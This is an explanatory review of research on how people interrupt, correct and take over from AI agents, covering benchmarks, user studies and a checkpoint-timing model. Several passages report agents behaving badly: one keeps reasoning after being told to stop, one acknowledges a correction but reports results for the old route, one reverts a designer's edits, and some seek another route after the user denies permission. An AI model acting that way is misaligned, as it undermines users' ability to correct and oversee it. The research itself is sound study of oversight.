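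Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and many had nothing to do with distrust. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users also took over once the agent had done its part, either because they had enough help to go on alone (7%) or because they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing the code (7%).

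### Waiting until the agent has finished

Interruptions are also a small share of the objections people make. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The second figure is approximate because a language model did the labelling, but it is about ten times the first.

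Developers have good reason to wait for a coding agent to finish, because the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and they can usually undo a change to code. Someone watching an agent fill in a payment form has a stronger reason to stop it halfway, so an interruption rate from coding probably isn't a good guide to how often people would interrupt a purchase.

Interruption rates in SWE-chat stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the code that the developer kept. Baumann and colleagues found it surprising that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which was less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had reported that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted, but its dataset covers different people and mostly different months. The main SWE-chat analysis doesn't compare newer and more experienced users, so it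 can't confirm that interruptions rise with experience.

An interruption can also end the session. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions that their language model had rated least successful. In one of the most common patterns, the user interrupted and the session ended before the agent had produced anything useful.

### Skill at the task

Time spent with an agent is different from skill at the task. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated how expert the user seemed in each of about 400,000 sessions. Each message led to about five actions by the agent in a typical novice session and about twelve in an expert session. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of the rest.

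Under Lee and Moray's rule, an expert's greater confidence in her own ability gives her more reason to take over, but she can also give clearer instructions, which makes the agent more likely to succeed and raises T along with S. She can probably also spot and correct mistakes quickly, so watching and switching take less effort. A novice whose agent gets stuck may be unable to correct it or do the work herself, so she gives up.

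Some of this pattern may come from how Claude rated expertise. One sign it looked for was whether the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected her, so a user who steered the agent well was more likely to be rated an expert.

More correction can still be a bad sign in comparisons between agents. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real coding sessions, has a simulated user work with different agents on the same tasks, and reports that agents needing more correction performed considerably worse. The simulated user can't interrupt an agent partway through a turn, so the result applies to corrections between turns. Because every agent faces the same simulated user, differences in correction mostly reflect the agents. In Anthropic's data, users, tasks and approval settings all vary, so a high interruption rate could come from any of them.

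## What happens to control after a user corrects the agent?

The traveller typed a message telling her agent to buy from the airline instead, and it did. But if an agent handles a correction badly, the user has to correct it again, finish the work herself or give up on the agent.

### Five places where a correction can fail

After the traveller's message, the agent has to stop, decide which finished work to keep, work out what she wants, revise the rest of its plan and start working again. If any of these steps fails, she can see that something went wrong but may not know which step failed.

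| Stage | Example of a failure | What she would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent submits the agency's form before it processes her message. | Take over and try to cancel. |
| Keep or undo finished work | It forgets the 11:10 flight it had found and searches from the beginning. | Correct it again, or take over if it has left a mess. |
| Interpret the correction | It takes "the airline" to mean any airline and opens the wrong one's site. | Correct it again in more detail. |
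| Revise the remaining plan | It opens the right site but no longer looks for an arrival before noon. | Correct it again, then take over if it drops something else. |
| Resume | It agrees to use the airline's site and then does nothing. | Wait, then finish alone or give up. |

The last column is informed guesswork, because nobody has counted how users respond to each kind of failure. A small extension of the cost rule for takeovers does suggest why a failed correction would push people towards taking over. Let q be the chance that a correction works, C the effort of writing it and checking the result, and E, as before, the effort of doing the remaining steps herself. If she takes over now, she spends E. If she tries a correction first and takes over only if it fails, she spends C for certain and E with probability 1 − q. Correcting first is cheaper when

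C + (1 − q) × E < E, or q > C ÷ E

With E at $10 and C at $2, a correction is worth trying if its chance of working, q, is more than 20%. A failed attempt lowers the user's estimate of q, so she is less likely to try a second. When only two clicks remain and E is $1, a correction that costs $2 isn't worth writing, even if it were certain to work. The rule leaves out the damage an agent can do by misreading a correction. Including that damage would make her take over sooner.

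### Web agents that receive new instructions

How large q is depends on the agent. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how often web agents finish a task correctly after the user changes the request partway through. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. It has three kinds of interruption:

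- *Addition* supplies a missing detail, such as "it has to land before noon".
- *Revision* corrects a mistake, such as "I meant Thursday, not Friday".
- *Retraction* removes a requirement, such as "forget the price limit".

Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each original task as a faulty first request and a later message that fixed it. Together, the two had to mean the same as the original task so that the original answer still applied. The researchers checked every message by hand. They first ran each agent on the faulty request to count how many actions it took. Then they replayed the run, inserted the later message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue.

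The table shows the percentage of tasks each of the six models completed correctly with the message, then the percentage without it. The percentages come from Zou and colleagues' counts of successes and failures in matched pairs of runs.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 / 13 | 54 / 2 | 52 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 13 | 41 / 4 | 39 / 26 |
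| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 / 8 | 37 / 5 | 38 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 / 12 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 16 |
| Qwen3 | 27 / 8 | 26 / 1 | 28 / 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 2 | 19 / 13 |

Agents use the new information, but even the best of them failed on nearly half the tasks after receiving it. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, so a user who doesn't have the result she wanted by then has some reason to stop waiting.

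The table doesn't show how much harm the interruption did, because its baseline is the runs without a message. Those agents worked from a faulty request and had little chance of producing the right answer. A fairer comparison would give the agent the complete, correct request at the start. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Opus failed 45% of the addition tasks because it handled the message badly or would have failed them anyway. Each message was also supposed to be essential to getting the right answer, but in the retraction tasks Opus got it in 30% of the runs without one, which suggests that some messages weren't needed.

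The effect on efficiency is also hard to interpret. In the addition tasks, runs with the message took about as many actions as runs without it. The average difference ranged from 0.99 fewer for Opus to 0.82 more for Sonnet. The agents wrote more text with the message, from 38 extra tokens (short pieces of words) for Qwen3 to about 1,700 for Haiku. In the revision tasks, Opus needed 12.0 actions with the message and 16.3 without it. In the retraction tasks, it needed 12.1 and 20.2. Much of that reduction may come from no longer pursuing a request that was wrong or too restrictive.

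A message turned a success into a failure in one to five of the 165 addition tasks, depending on the model. Sonnet took about 22 extra actions on average in its four cases. Haiku wrote about 2,600 extra tokens in the addition tasks that it failed both with and without the message. To a user watching, the agent would look like it was working hard on the correction without making progress.

Zou and colleagues also split the missing information across three messages. Opus completed 21% of tasks after one message, 36% after two and 42% after all three. They conclude that further updates generally help, which is unsurprising when each supplies something the agent needs. However, Opus did worse when the information was spread over three messages (42%) than when it all came in one (52% to 55%). DeepSeek and Mistral also did worse, while Sonnet and Haiku did about the same. Because the rewritten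 tasks were different, this comparison only weakly suggests that a string of small corrections works less well than one complete correction.

All these messages change *what* the user wants. The traveller's correction changed only *how* the agent should get it, and InterruptBench has no messages of that kind. The models are also about a year old. Newer ones probably score higher, but the benchmark would still need real users to show what people do when a correction fails.

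### Why a late correction costs more

If an agent has only written a plan, it can change the plan by writing another. Once it has acted on a website, the effects of its actions remain there. Suppose the traveller objects at different moments in the booking:

- Before the agent opens the agency's page, it only has to go somewhere else.
- Once it has typed her name, it also has to leave a half-filled form behind.
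- Once it has opened an account, the agency has her date of birth, and going to the airline doesn't remove it.
- Once it has paid, someone has to ask for a refund and perhaps accept a cancellation fee.

By the last stage, responding correctly to her message requires work she never delegated. To ask for a refund, the agent has to contact a company in her name and decide how much money she is willing to lose. She may well prefer to handle that herself, so a late correction can lead a user to take over even if the agent understands it perfectly.

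Information left on a page from before a correction can also make the agent's later work wrong. Zou and colleagues describe an agent that is using a map site to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After it fills in the starting point and presses "Go", the user adds that the trip should start at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old address in the "From" box and reports the times for the old route. In the successful run, it changes the address and has the site recalculate the routes before answering. Both runs end with a plausible comparison, so a user who wasn't watching the "From" box could accept the wrong one.

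Zou and colleagues tested timing directly by inserting the message 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through. They conclude that the strongest models do best when the message comes late, while weaker ones do worse the later it comes. Opus's results fit this, rising from 47% at the earliest point to 57% at the latest, while Sonnet's fell slightly, from 47% to 42%.

The evidence about the weaker models is unreliable. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical scores on every website at 40%, 60% and 80%, and Qwen3 and Mistral have identical scores at 80%, which is almost certainly a copying error. Haiku's overall score at 60% is 28% in these results but 38% in the main experiment.

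Opus may have benefited from late messages because it had already learned to navigate the site. Zou and colleagues also chose messages that did not invalidate the agent's earlier progress, so their results provide little evidence about a message that arrives after the agent has paid the wrong seller, when lateness should matter most.

### Corrections that arrive in mid-thought

Many agents run on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate thinking before they answer or act. A user's message can arrive during that thinking. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied what happens then, using maths and programming problems. They let a model think through a problem once and recorded the whole chain. They then cut the chain at a chosen point, inserted a message and had the model continue. Their main measure is

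A(X) = the probability that the final answer is correct when the message comes after a fraction X of the thinking

They varied X from 0.1 to 0.9 and found a different failure with each of three kinds of message: an instruction to stop and answer immediately, an instruction to hurry, and a change to the problem.

When told to stop thinking, the model closed its thinking as instructed but continued reasoning inside the answer (*reasoning leakage*), which could be up to ten times its usual length. In programming problems, it sometimes kept reasoning in the code comments. A user who asks an agent to stop and report might get pages of further work.

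Some models *panicked* when asked to hurry. They abandoned their thinking almost at once and gave a wrong answer, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues count a case as panic if the model ends its thinking after using less than 1% of the space it has left. By that definition, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of attempts at competition maths problems when the request to hurry came 30% of the way through.

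*Self-doubt* followed changes to the problem, so it is the failure most relevant to a user's correction. In one example, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and an update corrects the lowest score to 1. The model's reasoning identifies the conflict with the original problem, questions which version is right, and may continue with the old one. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when updates came late in the reasoning. When they came 30% of the way through, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors that followed, though GPT-OSS showed little of it.

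Wu and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding a few first-person sentences after the update, saying that the model had verified that it came from the user. This eliminated the problem on the two easier maths sets and reduced it on the harder maths and programming tasks. With the added sentences, continuing from the work already done usually took less computation than starting again.

Some of the doubt may arise because the researchers inserted the message into the model's own thinking, where a user's words don't normally appear. Questioning text of unknown origin also makes some sense, since a web page could contain a fake instruction. An agent needs a reliable way to tell that a correction comes from its user, and a sentence saying so would be easy to forge.

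Delivering the message between turns may avoid these failures. *Never Stop Thinking*, a September 2026 paper on agents that can start working before the user has finished speaking, reports no leakage, premature answers or retractions caused by messages inserted between turns. But an agent in the middle of a long step would take longer to respond to "stop". Spoken assistants that allow interruptions mid-sentence have a related problem, which *EchoChain* (2026) calls "contextual inertia". The model receives the new information but keeps talking as if nothing had changed.

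Reasoning models can cope well with other disturbances. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that the two strongest models tested stayed above 99% accuracy after researchers inserted up to five wrong steps into their reasoning. But a model that recovers very well from wrong steps could still be poor at accepting corrections, because recovering requires keeping to the original problem, while accepting a correction requires giving up part of it.

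Wu and colleagues have since tested some newer models, with similar results. GPT-OSS-120B leaked less reasoning than the 20B version but panicked more often (52.8% against 30.7%). Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano followed the same general pattern as the earlier models. The researchers could not interrupt GPT-5.4-Mini's real thinking, because OpenAI does not give outsiders access to it, so they turned that thinking off and had the model write its reasoning as part of its answer. All three failures appeared, but Wu and colleagues warn against treating this as a test of the model's normal reasoning. Outsiders therefore still do not know how the leading commercial models respond to a correction in mid-thought.

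### Designers who stopped correcting

Neither of these benchmarks includes a person who might lose patience. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched professional designers work alongside an agent in Figma, a design program. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, took spoken requests and built web pages step by step on a canvas that the designer could also edit.

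In the first study, ten designers each made one section of a web page and then a whole page. They liked watching the agent work. One said that seeing it create a button was enough, without having to read a paragraph of explanation. Watching also gave them ideas about where to step in, and several wanted to change the design themselves to show the agent what they meant.

The agent handled such changes badly because it did not record who had made them. After each round of work, it only compared the canvas with its earlier state. If a designer moved a heading while the agent was working, the agent could misread the change or put the heading back. In terms of the five stages, it failed to keep the designer's finished work and to recognise the edit as a correction.

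Designers who experienced this avoided intervening while the agent worked, and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. So besides correcting the agent again, taking over or giving up, a person can leave it alone and either put up with the result or fix it later. A low rate of intervention could therefore mean that people have learned that intervening doesn't work.

Son and colleagues don't report how many designers had an edit reversed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Six of the ten also said earlier experience with other agents had made them reluctant to interrupt, for fear of derailing the work. Some might have held back even if this agent had responded perfectly.

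### An agent that tracks its user's edits

Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, to fix the problem. CLEO records the changes a user makes while it is idle, and separates the user's changes from its own while it is working. It revises its plan only if the user's changes conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Users can also give it new spoken instructions at any time, or press a button to end its work.

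Twelve designers used CLEO for two tasks lasting 70 minutes in total. The next day, they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been doing. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each of which ran from a request to the end of the agent's work on it. A turn could include several kinds of behaviour:

- In 70.20% of turns, the designer watched the agent without intervening for at least part of the time.
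- In 69.41%, the designer left it alone and did something else.
- In 33.73%, the designer worked on the design at the same time as the agent.
- In 26.67%, the designer gave it spoken guidance or a new task.
- In 7.06%, the designer stopped it before it had finished.

A designer working at the same time as an agent can do more than correct it. She might edit the element the agent was building, change one item as an example for it to follow, or complete a step it hadn't reached. She might also copy some or all of the agent's unfinished work and develop the copy separately. Some of these actions aren't clearly takeovers. If she completes one pending step while the agent continues with another, she has done part of its job without taking control from it.

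Six triggers led designers to step in while they were watching. The table shows the share of turns in which each occurred.

| Trigger | Share of turns | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's unfinished work gave the designer an idea | 4.31% | Work alongside |
| The designer wanted to see or use a result early | 14.51% | Work alongside |
| The design was ready for fine detail | 9.80% | Work alongside |
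| The agent followed a valid but unintended interpretation | 10.59% | Work alongside, instruct or stop |
| The quality of the work fell too low | 15.29% | Work alongside, instruct or stop |
| The designer thought of a new task for the agent | 15.29% | Instruct or stop |

The unintended interpretation is closest to the traveller's complaint, because the agent did something reasonable that the user hadn't meant. It occurred in about 27 of the 255 turns. Son and colleagues don't report how often each trigger led to each response, so we can't tell in how many of these turns the designer stopped the agent.

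Four *enabling factors* influenced which response a designer chose:

- *Knowledge of the agent.* Designers who didn't yet know what CLEO could do with a task tended to keep watching, even after something had gone wrong, to find out.
- *The importance of their own work.* Those absorbed in something else left the agent alone. Those with nothing else to do were more likely to work alongside it.
- *The easier way to explain.* They edited the design if showing was easier, spoke if telling was easier, and stopped the agent if they weren't sure how to intervene.
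- *The expected response.* They edited or spoke if they thought that would lead to a good result, and stopped the agent if they thought it couldn't do the task at all.

The last factor is essentially q, the designer's estimate of the chance that a correction will work. The factor before it also matters in practice, since a user may stop an agent simply because she doesn't know how to correct it.

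Son and colleagues combine the triggers and factors into a decision model. In it, a user watches the agent if she doesn't know what it can do. If she does know, she considers whether her own work matters more. If it does, she leaves the agent alone, and if not, she watches it. When a trigger occurs, she makes edits, instructs the agent, stops it or lets it continue, depending on the enabling factors. Unless she has stopped it, she then reconsiders whether her own work matters more, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes. Users in this model keep remaking the choice to delegate, so a designer who has finished her own section may start watching an agent she had been ignoring.

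Son and colleagues built the model from these 255 turns and revised it until it fitted them, so the good fit isn't evidence that it would predict anyone else's behaviour. The model also makes the choice look more orderly than it probably feels, although they say they don't mean it to describe a conscious procedure.

It seems likely that people intervene more when an agent respects their edits, but comparing the two studies can't establish this. They had different participants and tasks, CLEO had new controls as well as better tracking, and Son and colleagues give no rate of simultaneous work for the first agent. They also don't report how often CLEO interpreted an edit correctly, or what designers did after it got one wrong.

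### Being able to change the result

Being able to change a system might keep people using it, regardless of how much their changes improve its work. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) provides the best-known evidence, though it studied statistical forecasts rather than agents. The same researchers had earlier found that people often reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than people's.

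In their first experiment, 288 participants estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could base their estimates on a statistical model, which the researchers truthfully told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Dietvorst and colleagues varied what participants could do with the model's forecasts:

| If they chose the model, participants could | Share who chose it |
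|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% |
| Adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |

People who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.71 on average. Participants who could make changes also earned more, mainly because more of them relied on the model. In a second experiment, the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference to how many people chose the model. In a third, people who could modify forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to choose an algorithm again. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but don't much mind how little they get.

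This aversion isn't universal. The same researchers found that most people would use an algorithm if they had not yet seen how it performed, and *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) notes that people already rely widely on algorithmic advice when they shop, travel and invest. But a user who has just corrected an agent knows that it is imperfect, so the experiments with imperfect forecasts seem more relevant.

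If the result carries over to agents, a small but reliable means of correction may be enough to keep people delegating, and designers needn't give them control over every step. The traveller, for instance, might happily let her agent choose the flight, the seat and the fare if she could change the seller.

Several differences make this uncertain. When a participant changed a forecast from 60 to 65, it became 65. The model couldn't misinterpret the change, undo it or lose track of the other 19 forecasts. Without that guarantee, users may stop making corrections. In the first CLEO study, designers were free to edit the canvas but gave up doing so when the agent reversed their edits. Being able to make corrections that don't work may even be worse than not being able to make any, because the user spends effort on them.

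Forecasts also have no side effects, so participants never had to cancel a purchase before making a change. Each adjustment affected one student, while the traveller expects her correction to apply to everything the agent does next. Participants chose whether to use the model only once, before making their 20 forecasts, so the experiment measured whether the *option* of adjusting its forecasts made people adopt it, not whether they would let it continue after successfully correcting it.

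### Does a successful correction prevent a takeover?

The traveller's correction worked, but a minute later she took over anyway to type her password. Takeovers like this would happen even if the agent handled every correction perfectly. In other cases, it is reasonable to expect people to keep delegating to an agent that does what they tell it, but no study here has tested this. The direct evidence on what people do after a failed correction comes from a group of ten designers, an unreported number of whom became less willing to intervene at all.

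Even if logs of real use showed many more takeovers after failed corrections, they would not establish that the failures caused the takeovers. A hard task makes corrections more likely to fail and also gives people more reason to finish the work themselves. Skilled users may write clearer corrections and also be more patient, which would make both failed corrections and takeovers less common among them.

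A causal test would have to randomize whether a correction succeeds. Researchers could secretly control the agent, as Cheng and colleagues did, and have it take the same unexpected route for everyone. When a participant sends a correction, a computer would randomly choose whether the agent follows it, misreads it, or acknowledges it and carries on as before. A separate group, assigned at the start, could watch the agent or take over but not correct it. Comparing that group with everyone who could send a correction, whether or not they did, would show how much the option itself matters.

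The groups should have the same amount of work left when the researchers start counting takeovers. Otherwise, participants whose corrections failed would also have more work left, and the researchers couldn't tell which of the two affected the number of takeovers. The researchers would also need to record why people took over, since how often they handed control back wouldn't show this. They should also offer each participant a second task to see whether she delegates again.

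If 20% of people took over after a successful correction and 40% after a failed one, such an experiment could usually detect the difference with about 80 people in each group. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more people. The task would also have to matter to the participants.

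## When should an agent show its plan, report a change or ask?

The traveller's agent had several chances to tell her about the unknown agency. It could have named the agency in a plan before starting, told her when it left for the agency's site, asked before typing her name, or listed the agency in a summary after paying.

| Moment | What the agent provides | Mismatch it can catch | What it costs the user |
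|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | A plan to edit | A method that the plan names and she would reject | Reading and editing steps that may never cause trouble |
| During the task | A notice that the plan has changed | A departure from the plan, if she sees the notice in time | A short distraction |
| During the task | A confirmation point | An unwanted step before the agent takes it, or an error before it spreads | Time to check, while the agent may sit idle |
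| After the task | A record of what the agent did | A departure that nobody noticed during the work | Reading the record and undoing what she can |

### Editing the plan first

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent running on GPT-3.5 Turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights, setting an alarm and repaying a credit card. The agent wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action.

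Each participant worked in one of four conditions. Some could edit the plan, and some could supervise the execution by approving, correcting or replacing each action. The table shows the average plan quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of tasks with a correct result.

| What the user could do | People | Plan quality | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63 | 3.8 | 54% |
| Supervise the execution | 64 | 3.8 | 53% |
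| Edit the plan | 61 | 3.6 | 47% |
| Both | 60 | 3.7 | 56% |

Overall differences in correct results were not statistically significant, but results on some individual tasks changed a lot. In one task, the user wanted two currency exchanges and the agent's plan put both into a single step. Since the agent could take only one action per step, it always missed one exchange if nobody edited the plan. Editing the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%.

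Three of the six plans were correct from the start, and letting people edit them made the results worse. For example, the alarm task succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it.

Supervising execution helped most when the task was to plan a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, supervision raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. He and colleagues conclude that involving users in execution brings steadier benefits than involving them in planning, though supervision made a significant difference to correct results only on the trip task.

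Neither editing the plan nor supervising its execution changed how much people trusted the agent overall or helped them judge when to trust it. In all four conditions, people's trust matched the quality of the plan only about half the time. Both activities increased workload. People who edited plans were less confident about the planning, and people who supervised were less confident about the execution. Their lower confidence may have been warranted, since the agent was wrong on nearly half the tasks.

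### Why people approve a flawed plan

Among people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. He et al. think the plans misled people because they looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required. A person checking the currency plan against the request would find both exchanges in it. The flaw mattered only because of how the software turned steps into actions. A tutorial had explained that rule, but many people still missed the flaw.

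This explanation is reasonable, but the study didn't compare plausible plans with clumsy ones. All three flawed plans were also for tasks people rated as riskier, so the effects of risk and plan quality are hard to separate.

A plan can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the traveller's agent had proposed to find flights under $400 that land before noon, choose the cheapest and pay. This plan fits her request, so she would probably have approved it, but the agent could still have bought the ticket from the agency. To rule that out, the plan would have needed to name the seller. An agent can't list every detail, but its plan can include the choices that determine who gets the user's money or personal information.

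A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result. In 235 of 717 cases with a top-rated plan, the agent, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, still got the task wrong, usually because it filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Newer agents should do much better, but a user who approves a plan still has to check whether the agent followed it.

People may read plans more carefully than requests to approve single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Hyrax, a vendor whose blog relays Anthropic's data, says they reject 39% of plans. Some of that gap must come from the prompts themselves, since most probably concern safe, routine commands.

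### Reporting a change of plan

Participants in the TU Delft study could not revise the plan once the agent had started, even if they noticed a missing step. In ordinary use, agents often change plans partway through. An agent can notify the user of a change without stopping work, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' study disagreed about whether they would want that notice immediately or at the end.

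Reporting every change would soon hide the important ones, so it makes more sense for an agent to report only changes that affect something the user approved or would find hard to undo. Some changes also justify stopping to ask. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps, includes tasks in which the agent could complete a purchase but the user has told it to ask first if the price has gone up.

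*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to do a task after a user denies permission. If the traveller refuses to let her agent use the agency's site, the agent may go to a different agency that is no more familiar to her. It should tell her where it plans to go instead.

### How people find an agent's mistakes

A notice only helps if the user reads it, whereas at a confirmation point the agent waits for the user. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how often an agent should stop for confirmation. They first watched eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and cooking soup in the video game *Overcooked*. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the others.

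Most people followed the same cycle:

- *Confirmation.* They compared the final screen with what they wanted.
- *Diagnosis.* If it looked wrong, they went through the log from the beginning to find the first wrong step.
- *Correction.* They told the agent how to fix that step.
- *Redo.* They waited while the agent repeated the step and everything after it.

Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step did not appeal either, and one participant said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself". One agent let people take control at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look.

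In five trials, people failed to identify an error. Three of these were in *Overcooked*, where people saw that something had gone wrong but expected the agent to fix it later. In the other two, it wasn't clear what counted as an error. For example, the agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. This resembles the traveller's case. The model that Zhou and colleagues later built leaves such cases out, because every step in it is either right or wrong.

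### A model of when to check

The model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the total time needed to finish a task correctly. In its simplest form, it has five variables:

- p is the chance that the agent gets a step right, provided all earlier steps were right. After one wrong step, every later state counts as wrong.
- c is the time the user needs to confirm the work at a checkpoint.
- d is the time she needs to inspect one step during diagnosis.
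- f is the time she needs to explain a correction.
- r is the time the agent needs to redo one step.

Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it at step j. The expected time from there to the end is

T(i, j) = c + p^(j − i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

Here m is the position of the first error, the sum runs over m from i + 1 to j, and V(j) is the lowest expected time to finish once the user has verified step j. She always spends time c on the check. If she finds no error, she continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, she inspects each step up to m, explains the correction and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j. She then continues from step m − 1, the last one she knows is right.

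A computer solves this backwards from the last step, after which no time remains. It can use different values of p, c, d and r for each step, so it places more checks where errors are likely. The value of f doesn't affect where the checks go, because each error needs a correction no matter when the user finds it.

### A 20-step task

Zhou and colleagues simulated image editing with an agent that gets 91% of steps right. In their simulation, a check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10 seconds. With that accuracy, the agent has a 15% chance (0.91^20) of getting every step of a 20-step task right at the first attempt.

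Whether the user checks once at the end or after every five steps, the agent makes an average of (1 − p) ÷ p = 0.099 errors on each step before getting it right, or about two errors over the whole task. But the schedule affects how much work the agent has to redo after an error. If step 3 is wrong, the agent has to redo 18 steps if the user checks only at the end, but only three if she checks after step 5.

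To get the average number of steps redone, we add up the steps the agent would redo for an error at each position, then multiply by 0.099:

- One check at the end: 0.099 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 20.8 steps
- A check every five steps: 4 × 0.099 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 5.9 steps

The user also has to check again after each correction, which adds about two checks to either schedule.

| | One check at the end | A check every five steps |
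|---|---|---|
| Checks | 3.0 × 10 s = 30 s | 6.0 × 10 s = 60 s |
| Steps inspected | 12.6 × 3 s = 38 s | 5.3 × 3 s = 16 s |
| Steps redone | 20.8 × 10 s = 208 s | 5.9 × 10 s = 59 s |
| Total, before rounding | 275 s | 135 s |

Including the 200 seconds for the agent's first pass through the steps, the whole task takes 475 seconds with one check and 335 seconds with four planned checks, about 30% less. Neither total includes the time to write corrections.

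The best schedule is different if errors are rarer or checks take longer. This table shows the expected time in seconds, again excluding the first pass and the corrections.

| | One check at the end | Every ten steps | Every five steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 275 | 174 | 135 | 245 |
| Agent gets 99% of steps right | 39 | 36 | 50 | 205 |
| Each check takes 60 seconds | 424 | 373 | 434 | 1,344 |

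If each check takes 10 seconds, checking every five steps is quicker than checking once at the end unless the agent gets more than about 98.4% of steps right. If the agent gets 91% of steps right, checking every five steps is quicker as long as each check takes less than about 57 seconds. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their own simulation of a 16-step task. Their model placed a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, but only one check, at the end, when accuracy was 99%. Checks to catch ordinary errors should therefore become rarer as agents improve.

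Applying the model to unexpected routes requires redefining p as the chance that the user would *accept* a step. An agent might estimate this from her past corrections, but that would be hard for a choice she has never considered, such as which seller to buy a ticket from.

The model also measures only time, and redoing a step doesn't recover a payment. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the traveller would object to the seller, and cancelling the ticket would cost her $100. A check before payment that removed this risk would be worth $2 to her, which is probably more than the value of the ten seconds it takes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

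### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checkpoints with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent, whose speed and errors the researchers controlled, in three kinds of task:

| Task | Steps | Accuracy per step assumed by the model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping from a list | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
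| Playing *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Everyone did each kind of task with both schedules, with the error in the same position, and did one task without an error. Average completion time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%). People spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing errors and redoing work. Each check was also 38% shorter, because people had fewer recent steps to think about.

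Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. At the accuracies assumed in the model, about a third of real runs would have no error, and extra checks would only slow those down. Other runs would have several errors, so it's hard to know whether the average saving in real runs would be larger or smaller than in the study.

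Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. But the participants were recruited to supervise an agent and had nothing else to do while it ran, so someone answering email in another window might well feel differently.

The experiment shows that having some checks before the end is better than having none, but it doesn't show that people need this model to decide when to check. Participants never tried a simple rule such as checking halfway. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best of a range of schedules that placed checks at random.

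### Asking for missing information

At a checkpoint, the user looks for mistakes in finished work. An agent asks a question to get information it lacks, and the value of asking also depends on when the answer arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and gave it back at different points, without waiting for the agent to ask. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of short tasks that involved software tools.

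| What was missing | Answer 10% of the way through | At 50% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| An input, such as which data to use | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |

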